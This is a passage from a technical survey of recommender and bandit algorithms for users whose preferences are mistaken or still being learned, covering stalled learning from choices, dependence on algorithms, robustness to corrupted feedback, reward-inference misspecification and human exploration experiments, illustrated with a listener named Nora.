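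The obvious policy, recommending the route that looks better if θ is at the midpoint of the interval, can leave the app unable to learn from the driver's choice. Suppose the interval has shrunk to 0.2–0.5, so the app uses 0.35, but the true θ is 0.5. On a trip with x = 1 and z = −0.4, the app calculates 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05 and recommends B, although A is better by 0.1. The driver can't see z. From the advice she infers only that z is below −0.35, which makes it −1.03 on average, so she expects A to be worse by 0.53 and takes B. She would have made the same choice with any θ in the interval, so her choice doesn't help the app narrow it.

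In this example, a choice can narrow the interval only on very unusual trips, with x beyond about ±3.3, and even then only after one of the two possible recommendations. That happens for roughly one driver in 10,000. Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 choices with this interval, and none narrowed it.

They prove that the chance of an informative choice is at most

exp(−constant / width of the interval).

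Halving the width squares this limit, so a chance of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000. With T drivers, learning practically stops once the width is of order 1/log T. The loss per driver is proportional to the square of the app's remaining error, so the total loss grows like T/(log T)², which is almost linear. This result depends on extreme trips being very rare, as they are under the model's normal distribution.

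A driver's choice to ignore the advice is very informative, because it cuts the interval by more than half. Komiyama and Noda therefore warn platforms against judging a recommender by how often people follow it. A high rate may mean either that the advice is good or that users can no longer correct it.

### Admitting uncertainty or exploring first

One remedy is for the app to have a third message, telling the driver that the two routes look about equally good. In the simulations, the app sends it when the estimated difference is less than a quarter of the interval's width, or 0.075 in the example. The driver with z = −0.4 would receive it and infer that z is close to −0.35. Since she knows θ is 0.5, she takes A, the better route, and the app learns that θ is probably in the upper half of the interval.

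The app sends this message less often as the interval shrinks, but the loss per driver falls faster. The expected loss between one substantial narrowing and the next is proportional to the interval's width. These losses form a shrinking geometric series, so their total stays below a constant no matter how many drivers arrive.

The other remedy keeps two messages but explores first. The app chooses its advice so that, after one of the two messages, a driver would be exactly undecided if θ were at the midpoint of its possible range. Her choice then shows which half of the range contains θ. With 10,000 drivers, the app explores until the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes eight halvings, and then gives straightforward advice. The total loss grows no faster than in proportion to log T. However, the early drivers get poor advice and may stop using the app. The method also requires knowing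 T and the distribution of congestion.

The table gives the average total loss over 5,000 simulated runs with 10,000 drivers each.

| Policy | Messages | Proven growth of the loss | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the route that looks better | 2 | almost linear | 11.82 |
| Maximise the current driver's expected benefit | 2 | almost linear | 12.37 |
| Explore first | 2 | at most log T | 3.23 |
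| Say when the routes look equal | 3 | at most a constant | 0.127 |

The third message reduces the loss by 99%, but the loss was already small. The total was 11.82, or about 0.001 per driver, on a scale where congestion has a standard deviation of 1. The stall matters mainly to a platform with very many users. The evidence consists of proofs and simulations and includes no data from real drivers.

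The remedies also assume that every user is an expert. If a music service told Nora that jazz and folk looked equally good for her, she would pick folk, because she underrates jazz. The service would then discard the half of the interval that contains her true taste. With a user who is still learning, the service would first have to check whether her answer is reliable, as RAES does.

Janssen and Mauring (2025), in *Dual Learning*, find a related pattern in a model of consumers who search a platform for a product. A monopoly platform observes which products they inspect and buy. It experiments with its rankings at first, and later ranks only products that early consumers bought.

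Economic research on incentivised exploration studies systems that know more than their users but depend on them to try unfamiliar items. Each user wants the best item for herself and has no reason to test an unfamiliar one for the benefit of later users. In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), Kremer, Mansour and Perry show that a planner can get early users to explore by controlling what they know. If a service recommends an obscure record sometimes because earlier listeners loved it and sometimes to get a first opinion, a listener who can't tell which may still do best to play it. Immorlica and colleagues (2020) instead show each user the choices and results of a preselected group of earlier users. The systems in this research learn from outcomes, so they benefit when users follow their advice, unlike the navigation app, which sees only choices and loses information when users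 obey.

### Good advice and self-knowledge

Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, study a case where the algorithm keeps learning but the user doesn't learn much about herself. She can see some of a film's features beforehand, such as its genre, but discovers others only by watching it, such as a surprise ending. Her true utility is a weighted sum of all these features. She is unsure of the weights and updates her beliefs about them by Bayes' rule after each film.

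The algorithm describes each film by r factors learned from other people's ratings. These factors also capture features the user can't see before watching. The algorithm records how much she enjoys each film, so her ignorance of those features doesn't distort its data, as it would if the algorithm recorded only her choices.

Rafieian and Zuo compare two users. The *self-exploring* user ignores the algorithm and chooses by Thompson sampling, based on the visible features. Her regret over T films is at least

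ℓ·T,

where ℓ is the average difference in utility between the best film and the film that looks best on its visible features. The *dependent* user always watches what the algorithm recommends, and her regret is at most

noise · √(2·r·H·T).

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of the random part of her enjoyment, and H is the entropy of the algorithm's initial beliefs about which film is best for her. Rafieian and Zuo set the noise to 0.5 and r to 40, based on earlier work on films. For a catalogue of 3,706 films and an algorithm that knows nothing about her at first, the limit is about 12.8·√T. If ℓ is 0.5, following the algorithm is certain to be better after about 660 films.

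Dependence is therefore rational in this model, even for a user who knows her own taste perfectly, because she can't see the hidden features. But the linear loss also reflects the odd assumption that the self-exploring user keeps judging films by their visible features even after watching them. If she could return to films she had enjoyed, as Nora can return to a favourite record, she would avoid part of this loss.

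Rafieian and Zuo measure how dependence on the algorithm affects a user by *counterfactual regret*, the loss she would suffer in a given period if she had to choose without the algorithm. They estimate it with ratings from 400 MovieLens members who each rated more than 420 films. For each member, they set aside 20 rated films as a test and simulate which of the others she would have watched with and without the algorithm. The visible features are the film's average rating and the 50 most common tags.

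The algorithm made better choices among the test films than a simulated user who knew her own weights from the start. Members with moderately unusual tastes gained the most. Average ratings already served mainstream members well, and for the most unusual members the algorithm had few similar people to learn from.

The dependent user's beliefs moved away from their starting point more slowly than the self-exploring user's. This is weak evidence that she learned less, since beliefs can also move in the wrong direction. Her higher counterfactual regret is stronger evidence. When she had to choose alone, she chose worse than the self-exploring user, although both had started with the same beliefs. The algorithm had settled on a narrower range of films, so she learned less about the rest.

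Rafieian and Zuo then made the algorithm unavailable at random. When it was unavailable in 30% of periods, the user chose about as well on her own as the self-exploring user, and her overall regret stayed close to that of a user who depended fully on the algorithm. Such breaks could also be useful on a service that records only choices, because a choice made without advice shows the user's own opinion.

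The ratings in this study are real, but the viewing decisions and the learning are simulated, so nobody observed members becoming more or less dependent on recommendations. People who have rated over 420 films are also not typical users. Rafieian and Zuo suggest a long randomised experiment to test their findings. They also assume that users learn only from watching films, but users may learn from the recommendations themselves. If Nora noticed that her service kept recommending jazz, she might reconsider her opinion of jazz before hearing another record.

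### Which items a user experiences together

What users learn depends on the combination of items as well as their variety. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who experiences several goods at once and can judge only the whole. Nora might listen to a mixed playlist and know how much she enjoyed it, but not how much each genre contributed.

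She estimates her weights by linear regression on all her past evenings. Let x list the amount of each genre in tonight's playlist, and let X_t be the matrix that summarises her experience, built in the same way as in the model behind RAES but from whole playlists. The *surprise* is her enjoyment minus what she expected. Her estimates then change by

X_t⁻¹x · surprise / (1 + xᵀX_t⁻¹x).

Because of the matrix X_t⁻¹, a surprise about one genre can change her opinion of others. Suppose she has had one evening of pure jazz, one of pure pop and three that mixed the two. She underrates jazz by 1.5 and overrates pop by 1. The table shows how her estimates change on average after one more evening. The "jazz and pop" evening has the same amount of each genre as the earlier mixed evenings.

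| Next evening | Average surprise | Change for jazz | Change for pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz only | +1.5 | +0.55 | −0.41 |
| Jazz and pop | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Two parts jazz to three parts pop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After an evening of jazz alone, she lowers her opinion of pop without hearing any, because she now gives jazz more of the credit for the mixed evenings. Both estimates move towards the truth. After an equal mixture, she likes both genres slightly more, so her opinion of pop moves further from the truth. In the last case, the mixture makes her two errors cancel, and the evening is on average exactly as good as she expected. A service could keep repeating that mixture without correcting either error, but it would have to know her errors to find the right proportions.

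A service that knows only her listening history can still influence how fast she learns. After her five evenings, the expected squared errors for the two genres add up to 1.14, if her enjoyment of an evening has a standard deviation of 1. Another equal mixture would lower the total only to 1.13, because she already knows fairly well how much she likes the two genres together. A pure jazz playlist of the same size, measured by the length of x, would lower it to 0.82. The most informative playlist of that size would lower it to 0.64, but it would have to contain a negative amount of pop, which is impossible.

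Della Lena and colleagues prove this pattern for any number of goods. A *popularity-biased* bundle repeats the dominant combination in the user's history, and is the most effective way for a recommender that doesn't know her errors to slow her learning. A *correlation-breaking* bundle varies what her history has varied least, and gives the largest immediate improvement. Where negative amounts are impossible, they suggest giving more weight to goods that she has rarely combined with others. The best long-run plan is to offer single goods in equal rotation. With ten genres and 1,000 records, this reduces the typical error for each genre to 0.1.

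The paper connects popularity-biased bundles with bestseller lists and Netflix's "Top 10", but those lists rank items by their popularity across many users, while the theorem concerns what is common in one user's own history. A worldwide hit in a genre that Nora has never tried would teach her a great deal.

Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the updating rule with 680 films. They treat 121 actors as the goods and box-office takings as the enjoyment of a single representative viewer. *Thor: Ragnarok* changes the estimated value of Leonardo DiCaprio, who isn't in the film, through his links with one of its actors, Cate Blanchett. They present the exercise only as an illustration. Takings also depend on budgets and marketing, and the exercise doesn't measure what any viewer learned.

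### Recommending for what a shopper will learn

People can also revise their preferences before they buy. Dzyabura and Hauser (2019), in *Recommending Products When Consumers Learn Their Preference Weights*, give the example of a car buyer who learns on test drives that she has undervalued boot space and overvalued sunroofs. Each test drive changes how she rates every other car, including those she has dismissed. The car she is most likely to buy today may therefore be a poor recommendation. Dzyabura and Hauser argue that a system can do better by suggesting products with varied features, or products that she undervalues.

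They test their recommendations on synthetic data and also report evidence that real consumers' weights change during a search. Theirs is the only work in this group with direct evidence that people learn. But these consumers learn by inspecting products, which is quicker and easier than living with them. A buyer can learn the size of a car's boot from a test drive, while Nora may need many evenings to find out whether she likes jazz.

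### When a seller gains from a mistake

Whether a company wants to speed up learning depends on how it makes money. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who charges the consumer exactly what she believes a good is worth, and who cares strongly about future profits. Suppose all goods cost the same to supply. Nora values folk at 2 and jazz at 1.5, although jazz is really worth 3 to her. The seller gains by helping her discover jazz, because she will then pay 3 for it. But if she wrongly valued pop at 3.5, the seller would earn more by preserving that mistake.

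A seller who doesn't know the buyer's preferences has to rely on a general expectation about whether new experiences will please or disappoint her. In a simplified version of the model where the seller offers the same bundle twice, the popularity-biased bundle is best if the seller expects disappointment, and the correlation-breaking bundle is best if the seller expects the buyer to be pleased. Della Lena and colleagues also prove that mistaken preferences never raise the combined welfare of buyer and seller. Overpayment only moves money from buyer to seller, but a mistake can also lead to the sale of the wrong good, which lowers their combined welfare.

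This incentive applies most directly to shops that set a price for each product. A music service with a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when Nora overrates a record. It might still recommend familiar playlists to keep her from cancelling after a disappointing evening, even when a few such evenings would help her learn what she likes.

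## What happens when the system assumes the wrong kind of user

To interpret Nora's choices, a music service has to assume something about how they go wrong. The table compares the four main assumptions. The learning user comes from Yao and colleagues' 2022 model, and t is the round number.

| | Noisily optimal user | Learning user | Shrinking errors | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | Only independent random mistakes | At most about B·t^γ times the item's unfamiliarity | At most M·t^(ρ−1) | Any size in one round, at most C in total |
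| Change over time | None | Falls as experience grows, if γ < 1/2 | The limit falls every round, if ρ < 1 | The adversary decides |
| Dependence on what she has consumed | None | Only similar items reduce the error | Allowed, but the limit ignores it | Allowed, but the budget ignores it |
| Where the error enters | Nowhere, apart from noise | Her perception | Her perception | The recorded choice |
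| What the system must know | That she picks the best item most often | Upper limits on γ and B, a lower limit on her starting experience | ρ | C, or an upper limit on it |

A service that mistakes a learner for a noisily optimal user can keep recommending the wrong genre to her forever, as Chan and colleagues proved for greedy learners. If the service instead mistakes a noisily optimal user for a learner, it teaches her a taste she already knows, and a single random error on her part can make RAES permanently discard her true taste.

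### When the service doesn't know ρ

A service can also choose the right model and give it the wrong number. RoSMID, the algorithm for shrinking errors, sets its learning rate from ρ. Cheng and colleagues also study a service that doesn't know ρ and faces errors that may come at any time, with a total of at most order T^ρ. It has to pick a learning rate of order 1/(d·T^ω), where ω lies between 1/2 and 1 and measures its caution. (The paper writes α for ω.) Apart from logarithms, its regret is then at most of order

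d·T^ω + √d·T^((1−ω)/2 + ρ) + d·T^ρ.

More caution lowers the second term and raises the first. Some users who make no errors still cause regret of at least order T^ω, so a better proof could not remove the first term. Each answer moves the algorithm's current favourite by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so the favourite takes about T^ω rounds to reach a best item that lies a fixed distance away.

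DBGD, the older gradient method, has a similar trade-off for a different reason. Its caution depends on the distance between the favourite and the trial items, which is of order T^(ω−1), with ω between 3/4 and 1. A wider distance makes true differences in utility easier to distinguish from Nora's errors, but the service then has to show her noticeably worse items in every round. For some linear utilities, this alone causes regret of order T^ω. With errors, the regret bound is √d·(T^ω + T^(1−ω+ρ)).

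Suppose T is 100,000 and ρ is 0.6, and ignore d and all constants. If the service knows ρ and the errors shrink, RoSMID's bound is T^0.6, or 1,000. With the standard learning rate, ω = 1/2, its bound when errors can occur at any time is T^0.85, or about 17,800. DBGD at ω = 3/4 has the same bound.

These two figures differ in what the service knows and in when the errors may occur. If the errors do shrink, the argument behind RoSMID's original rate still works with a badly chosen learning rate, and gives a bound equal to the largest of T^ω, T^ρ and T^(2ρ−ω). At the standard rate, this is about 3,160. The table shows the two effects separately.

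| Caution ω | Bound without errors | Bound if errors shrink, ρ = 0.6 | Bound if errors come at any time, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (standard rate) | 316 | 3,160 | 17,800 |
| 0.6 (rate for the correct ρ) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.73 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.9 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 |

If errors shrink, guessing ρ 0.1 too high or too low multiplies the bound by about 3.2. Too much caution provably does that much harm for some users, but the harm from too little caution is known only as an upper bound. A service designed to guard against late errors would choose ω = 0.73, and its bound for a user who makes no errors would be about 15 times as high as at the standard rate.

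Cheng and colleagues also simulated an unknown ρ, with five features, 100,000 rounds and true ρ values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. RoSMID ran at ω = 1/2 and DBGD at ω = 3/4. RoSMID had the lowest regret, and Sparring, which has no theoretical guarantee, did about as well. Doubler did worst, probably because its guarantee requires a linear link function and the simulated user had a logistic one. The paper describes this as a test with arbitrary errors, but the simulated errors followed the shrinking limit, so the test provides little evidence about the last column of the table. Sparring had failed against Yao and colleagues' learning users, whose errors depended on what they had heard. The two tests also used different utility functions, so the kind of error may not fully explain the difference in Sparring's results.

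### Guessing a limit on false answers

A service that expects an adversary has to know C, the number of false answers, to decide how much weight each answer gets. He and colleagues let it guess a limit G instead, and Di and colleagues do the same for duels. If C is at most G, the regret in a duel is at most of order

(d√T + dG)/κ.

If C exceeds G, the only guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T, which holds for any method.

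The regret bound therefore depends on the service's guess about the errors, not on the errors that actually occur. With five features and 100,000 rounds, and leaving out κ, a guess of √T, or about 316, doubles the bound from about 1,580 to 3,160, even if every answer is true. A guess of 1,000 raises it to about 6,600, and a guess of 10,000 to about 51,600. He and colleagues suggest √T because it leaves the order of the regret unchanged. But this guess allows for little error from users who are still learning. With M = 1 and ρ = 0.6, such a user's shrinking errors can be equivalent to about 420 reversals over 100,000 rounds, which exceeds 316.

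No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between low regret on clean data and robustness to corruption. He et al. prove that if an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most R, corruption of order R/d is enough to make its regret linear on some problem. An algorithm with low regret rarely tries the items it considers inferior, so an adversary can spoil nearly all of those trials with a small amount of corruption. If one of those items is actually the best, the algorithm can't learn this from the log. As with the gradient methods, an algorithm with regret of T^0.75 on clean data can withstand more corruption than one with regret of √T.

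This result requires an adversary who acts after seeing the system's chosen item. If the adversary has to commit beforehand, the COBE framework can turn a method that needs C as an input into one that doesn't. He and colleagues calculate that combining COBE with their algorithm would give regret of order d√T + dC′, where C′ is the sum of the largest error about any item in each round.

But COBE doesn't help with Nora. She underrates jazz every evening, whether or not the service offers any, so C′ grows in proportion to T. Her error appears in the log only when the service offers jazz, which is exactly how the adversary in the impossibility proof behaves.

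### A bias that never shrinks

Some people's judgements may stay wrong by the same amount forever, which would make a guarantee based on a corruption budget vacuous. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) gives such a budget to several imperfect sources of feedback, and both its upper and lower bounds on regret depend on the total deviation. To do better against a constant bias, a system must assume that the bias takes a particular form.

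Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, assume that each evaluator reports the true outcome of a comparison with a fixed probability, here called her reliability, and otherwise reports the opposite. Different evaluators arrive in turn to compare K items. The best item is the one with the highest average chance of beating the others. If item a truly beats b with probability p, then

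recorded share of wins for a = reliability · p + (1 − reliability) · (1 − p).

If the system knows the evaluator's reliability, it can solve this equation for p. Suppose jazz truly wins 73% of duels against folk. An evaluator with a reliability of 80% records a win for jazz in 63.8% of them, and the equation turns this back into 73%. An evaluator with a reliability of 20% records 36.2%, which also gives 73%. Feedback is useless only at a reliability of 50%, because the evaluator then records a win for jazz in half the duels whatever p is. Tang and colleagues find that feedback which consistently opposes the truth reduces regret just as feedback that matches it does.

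When several evaluators have compared the same pair, the system combines their records by least squares, which gives more weight to evaluators whose reliability is far from 50%. It then shows the two items with the highest optimistic estimates. The average loss per round is at most of order √(log T / T), divided by the average of (2 · reliability − 1)². This divisor is 0.36 if all evaluators are 80% reliable and 0.04 if all are 60% reliable, so the bound is nine times higher at 60%.

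If the system doesn't know how reliable the evaluators are, it estimates the items' chances of winning using its current reliability estimates, then re-estimates the reliabilities using those chances, and repeats. The regret bound then includes an extra term for the error in the algorithm's approximate confidence margins, so regret per round is guaranteed to approach zero only if the average error does too. In experiments, the methods reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with the baselines. They helped most when evaluators were strongly biased and the items were similar.

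Replacing every reliability and every p in the equation with one minus its value leaves all the recorded shares unchanged, so the system can't distinguish the two versions however much data it collects. For example, a crowd that is right 80% of the time about one ranking produces the same log as a crowd that is right 20% of the time about the reverse ranking. The system needs a reason from outside the data to prefer the first interpretation, such as an assumption that most people are right more often than wrong. In Tang and colleagues' algorithm, that reason has to come from the starting values.

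A single reliability value also cannot describe Nora's bias, because she is wrong about jazz but right about folk and opera. The service has no other evaluators of her taste whose answers it could compare with hers.

A bias can also persist because the system's past choices reinforce it. Faw, Caramanis and colleagues study this problem in *On Mitigating Unconscious Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, where rewards appear higher or lower depending on how often the system has picked each option. Their example is hiring, where stereotypes change with the make-up of the workforce. The upper-confidence-bound rule has linear regret if it ignores this bias. A listener who grows to like whatever she hears most would pose a similar problem.

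### How accurate must a model of the user be?

Methods that infer a person's utilities from her behaviour depend even more directly on the assumed model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. It measures this error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero if the two are identical.

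In the worst case, an arbitrarily small divergence between how a person behaves and how the observer assumes she behaves can ruin the inference. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her reward depends on one unknown parameter θ. She behaves exactly as the observer assumes unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times as likely as assumed to pick a number from one extremely narrow window. A number from that window is therefore strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, but an observer who doesn't know about the quirk infers something else. Hong and colleagues prove that for any recorded data from a continuous range of actions, there is a possible person with a quirk of this kind.

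Such a person is contrived, and Hong and colleagues get a much better result by excluding her. They assume *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most a constant times the divergence. Because this bounds the squared error, the divergence has to become about a hundred times smaller to make the bound on the error itself ten times smaller.

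Nora's case follows this pattern. If she underrates jazz by 1.5 and the service assumes she makes only random mistakes, the divergence is 0.27 and the inferred gap is wrong by 1.5. If she underrated jazz by only 0.15, the divergence would be about 120 times smaller and the error in the inferred gap would fall to 0.15. The service would then rank the two genres correctly, although it could still misrank genres closer in value.

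Hong and colleagues tested their bound on simulated people who held false beliefs about their surroundings, had too little patience, or were only partly trained in a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real players of the game, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed, and trained a program to imitate them. As the assumed model came closer to the real or simulated behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. These tests are encouraging but narrow, because the reward had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, while a listener's taste has many dimensions.

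Later work is less optimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to measuring error by the distance between two lists of reward parameters. Doubling every reward changes that distance but not which behaviour is best, and two rewards that rank all behaviours in opposite orders can be arbitrarily close if both are small. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and don't establish when log-concavity holds. Using a distance that reflects how the rewards rank behaviours, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

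*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two especially fragile assumptions, one about the discount factor, which describes how much a person values later rewards compared with immediate ones, and one about how her actions change her situation. Some very different rewards lead to the same behaviour under one discount factor. If the observer assumes a slightly different discount factor, the inferred reward includes part of the difference between those rewards, and that part can be any size.

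This result doesn't affect simple dueling models, because a single choice between jazz and folk involves neither assumption. It does matter if the service models Nora as someone who plans ahead and tries jazz tonight for the sake of later evenings. The model then has to include a guess about how patient she is.

Assuming less about the user limits what the system can learn. Guo and colleagues' example of a good learner who reveals only her favourite reflects a general limit. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that an observer who assumes only that a learner's average regret tends to zero can in general infer only her preferred action in each situation. The observer can infer more by assuming that the learner picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. But as the paper points out, the learner could follow that rule exactly only if she already knew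 the value of every action.

### Could the data show which user it is?

The choices alone can't show what kind of user made them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a person's preferences and a rule that turns them into actions. They prove that any preferences fit any behaviour if the observer can choose any rule. If Nora always plays folk, she may love folk and choose well, hate it and always pick what she likes least, or have no preferences and play folk out of habit.

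Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest explanation of behaviour need not be the right one. Explanations like these three are among the simplest because each adds almost nothing to a plain description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of human bias is more complex. An explanation that reverses both the preferences and the rule is also about as simple as the original, much like the reversed crowd in Tang and colleagues' model. The observer therefore has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

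With assumptions like these, a service can run an experiment to tell the four models apart. The table shows what each model predicts if Nora chooses between the same jazz and folk records at different times.

| Observation | Noisily optimal user | Learning user | Shrinking errors | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jazz after months without any jazz | Unchanged | About the same | Limited to an ever narrower range around 73% | Anything the budget allows |
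| Share of jazz after a hundred jazz records | Unchanged | Closer to her true preference | The same as after months without jazz | Anything the budget allows |
| Choices between a favourite and a record she can't stand | Almost always the favourite | Almost always the favourite, if she knows both well | Almost always the favourite, once errors are small | The worse record may win often |

The service could therefore give extra jazz to a randomly chosen half of its new subscribers and later compare the two groups' choices. If only the group with extra jazz changes its choices, the change comes from experience rather than the passage of time.

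The last row helps to distinguish errors in Nora's perception from falsely recorded choices. Errors of perception barely affect her choice between records of very different value, whereas randomly reversing 20% of the recorded choices would lower the favourite's share from 99% to about 80%. An adversary who knew about this check could leave the choices between such records unaltered. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more general version of the check, in which the system learns how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks whose rewards it already knows.

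Large errors are easy to detect. If Nora's share of jazz rises from 38% to 73%, the service needs about 30 duels before the rise and 30 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

The slow improvement that determines ρ is much harder to measure. With M = 1 and ρ = 0.6, the limit on Nora's error falls from 0.063 at round 1,000 to 0.01 at round 100,000. If she underrates jazz by that limit at both rounds, she chooses it about one percentage point more often at the later round. Detecting that change would take about 28,000 duels at each error level, or a year and a half per level at fifty choices a day. A thousand similar listeners could provide as many with 28 duels each per level, but averaging their choices could hide the few listeners whose errors never shrink.

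## Whether real users' errors shrink or their preferences move

Models of learning users assume that a person's taste stays fixed while her knowledge of it improves. Researchers who build these models cite psychological studies of exploration as support, but those studies did not test this assumption.

### What the cited studies measured

*Should I stay or should I go?* (Cohen, McClure and Yu, 2007) reviews how people and animals divide their choices between familiar and unfamiliar options. In the most relevant experiment it covers, by Daw and colleagues, people chose repeatedly among four options whose average payoffs kept changing slowly. Of the three rules the researchers compared, the one that best fitted people's choices was that they choose an option more often the better it seems. It fitted better than a rule that people usually take the option with the best record and occasionally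 pick another at random. The remaining rule added a bonus for options people know little about, and Daw and colleagues found no sign of that bonus.

This is evidence against the explorative user in the model behind BAIR, who accepts a genre because she is unsure about it. The result is consistent with the model behind RAES, which allows the bonus to be zero. Cohen and colleagues caution that the experiment's conditions, such as slowly changing payoffs, may have given people too little reason to seek information.

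*Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) did find deliberate exploration. Its participants played games that allowed either one choice or six. When they had six choices, they were more eager to gain information, and their choices were also noisier. People therefore seem to explore more when they have time to use what they learn. A music subscription has no fixed end, so Nora may have no reason to explore less next year than this year. The result is also hard to reconcile with models that use a fixed link function, because the same difference in utility can produce different odds depending on how far ahead the person is looking.

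In both experiments, the participants were learning about payoffs that someone else had set, not about their own tastes. The researchers measured exploration, which can fall while a person's beliefs stay wrong. Neither experiment gives a value for ρ. In the experiment by Daw and colleagues, errors couldn't have shrunk to zero, because what a participant knew about an option went out of date while she played the others.

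### Fifty rounds of music

A laboratory experiment with music comes much closer to Nora's situation. In each of 50 rounds, 140 people, mostly university students, chose one of four styles, listened to a one-minute sample and rated it on a ten-point scale. Of these, 68 chose among familiar styles (pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues), and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. To encourage honest ratings, the experimenters gave each participant a recording of ten tracks, and the tracks that participant rated higher were more likely to be included.

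The table shows how concentrated the choices were and how much people enjoyed the samples. The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of the four styles, so it is 0.25 for someone who spreads her choices evenly and 1 for someone who always picks the same style.

| | Rounds 1–12 | Rounds 13–25 | Rounds 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, familiar styles | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Concentration, unfamiliar styles | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
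| Average rating, familiar styles | 5.66 | 5.82 | 5.47 |
| Average rating, unfamiliar styles | 5.07 | 4.96 | 4.72 |

People explored most in the first dozen rounds, then settled somewhat, and after that their choices became no more concentrated. The experimenters fitted a model in which a listener updates her opinion of each style by Bayes' rule and adds a random term to it when she chooses. The model fitted considerably better when the random term could shrink over time. The term halved about every 13 rounds for unfamiliar styles and every 19 for familiar ones, which measures how fast exploration falls. Even so, people passed over the style they should have expected to enjoy most in 61.5% of rounds with unfamiliar music and 44.7% with familiar music.

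The model also gives the average distance between what listeners expected from a style and their lasting taste for it. Over the 50 rounds, this error fell from 1.88 to 0.50 points for pop and rock, from 2.28 to 0.43 for African music, and from 0.70 to 0.31 for classical and jazz, which the model treats as one style. If errors followed a power of the round number, ρ would be about 0.66, 0.57 and 0.79, respectively.

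These values are only a rough guide. Each rests on two points, so a different kind of curve would fit equally well. They also describe an average listener, while ρ limits a particular listener's error on every item. More importantly, the experimenters did not ask participants during the experiment what they expected. They inferred the starting opinions from listening habits and calculated the later ones with Bayes' rule, which guarantees that errors shrink on average.

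One piece of evidence for learning doesn't depend on that rule. Listeners enjoyed classical music and jazz more than their habits suggested, and pop and rock less. Habit is a crude measure of how much they expected to enjoy each genre, but Nora makes this kind of mistake about jazz.

People also differed widely in how much they explored. With unfamiliar music, the most open-minded participants, as measured by a personality questionnaire, explored five times as much as the least open-minded, and nearly half the participants spread their choices almost evenly throughout. A single learning exponent for all subscribers would fit many of them badly. Early exploration was associated with higher ratings only for familiar styles, where people who explored more at the start averaged 5.68 overall, against 5.43 for those who explored less. With unfamiliar styles, both groups averaged 4.87, partly because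 the explorers spent more time on music they liked less.

The falling ratings in the second half suggest *satiation*, a decline in enjoyment through repetition. The model represents it by adding α/(1 + n) points of enjoyment at the n-th sample of a style. This term falls by more than 80% between the first sample and the tenth, so the model predicts most of the satiation early in the session. The ratings of familiar music, however, fell mainly after round 25, which may be because some participants had grown tired of the headphones.

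### Tastes that people never test

Everyone in the music experiment had to listen to something 50 times, for free. When trying something new means giving something up, a person may sensibly never find out whether she likes it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, prove this for a consumer who is far better at learning than any real one. Her tastes are fixed, she knows which of them she hasn't yet learned, and one small portion of a good teaches her exactly how much she likes it. She tries an unpromising good only if the benefit she expects from knowing her taste later is greater than the enjoyment she gives up today.

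Suppose Nora could learn how much she likes jazz from one record. She thinks there is a 10% chance that jazz is worth 3 to her and a 90% chance that it is worth 1.33, which averages 1.5. Folk is worth 2. Choosing jazz tonight therefore lowers her expected enjoyment by 0.5, but there is a 10% chance that she gains 1 on each later evening, or 0.1 on average. Trying jazz is worthwhile if she expects to use what she learns on more than five later evenings. Experimenting therefore makes sense for a patient subscriber, but not for someone who cares little about next week or is choosing a once-in-a-lifetime holiday. Delaney and colleagues show that learning also fails more often when a person is poor or averse to risk, or when the good is expensive or rarely available.

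Under the theory, a person tries the goods she overrates and corrects her mistake, but she leaves alone the goods she underrates. As she gains experience, more of her remaining errors are therefore underestimates. Her choices settle down, but not necessarily on what she would like best.

To test this, Delaney and colleagues recruited 646 people online to buy imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but buyers saw only a guess that was off by up to 25 or 49 points, depending on their group. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its value. Each fruit appeared in a quarter or half of the rounds, while bread was always on sale and always worth 65 points.

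| | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Tried every fruit that was worth more than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
| Had tried all the fruits that looked better than bread, but not all that were | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Average error in beliefs at the end, in points | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 84.6% | 89.6% |

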